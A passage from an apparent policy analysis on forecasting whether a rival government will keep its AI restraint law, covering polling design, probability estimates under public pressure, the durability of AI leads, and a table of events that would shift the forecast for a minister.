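Polls can help here only if they mention a rival, and the Gallup question that drew 80 per cent support for AI rules didn't. A pollster could put that question to a whole sample, but first tell a random half that China would keep going at full speed. If the warning cut support from 80 per cent to 60, a majority would still favour the rules. But the rules would have lost a quarter of their supporters, and a president could expect the rest to come under heavy attack for helping China. The drop in a real race might be larger, because respondents to a hypothetical question haven't lived through a month of frightening headlines.

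In the example, the law passed under pressure is the better sign of restraint as long as the chance of future pressure is above 0.52. If the chance falls to 0.2, the forecast drops to 0.29, below the 0.39 for the law the president wanted.

Pressure can also persist in full without helping the rival. A coalition built on complaints about data centres, jobs or chatbots might fight hard to keep a law but not object if the government exempted the largest training runs, as long as they took place far from people's homes. If such pressure adds only 0.1 to the chance of restraint, the forecasts are 0.35 without pressure and 0.31 with it, and the order reverses again.

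Abiri argues against dropping the rules when a rival pulls ahead. Dropping them makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow development enough to matter, and if getting there first makes a country safer on balance. He argues that all three assumptions are weak. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

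If leads are that brief, a state that keeps its promise while its rival cheats loses less than it fears, and restraint requires less trust. However, those figures are old for AI, and users' preferences on a public website are a poor measure of military advantage. A narrow gap could also make matters worse, since each side would always be close enough to frighten the other. Leaders' behaviour, which the analyst is trying to forecast, depends on whether they believe a lead would last, so they could race even if Abiri is entirely right about the strategy.

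### What to tell the minister

A minister can't do much with a single figure such as 0.47, because he can't tell from it what would change the estimate. The analyst should give him separate estimates of belief and pressure. For the law passed under pressure, she might report a 36 per cent chance that the president fears a catastrophe, an even chance that the president will have left before the race becomes serious, and an 80 per cent chance that the pressure will last until then. She should also explain what the pressure is about and whether anyone involved would care about a secret military project.

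She should also list in advance the events that would change her mind.

| Event | Estimate of belief | Estimate of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A new leader takes office | Start again, at 0.30 or wherever the newcomer's record points | Little change, unless AI decided the election |
| The president privately refuses the army an exemption | Up | No change |
| The legislature gives AI inspectors a protected budget | Little change, or slightly down if it did so out of distrust | Up, and likelier to last |
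| The law's main supporters turn to jobs or data centres | No change | Down, as far as training is concerned |
| A serious AI accident | Up | Up |
| The rival releases a clearly better model | Little change, but a frightened leader may now prefer to race | Probably down |

The minister's own government can cause some of these events. If it announces a crash programme to build the most advanced AI, companies in the other country will quote the announcement when they ask for the law's repeal. The voters the president signed the law to please may also change their minds. In the example, that would lower the chance of restraint from 0.47 to 0.29. The minister might then watch the other country race and conclude that it had never meant to slow down.
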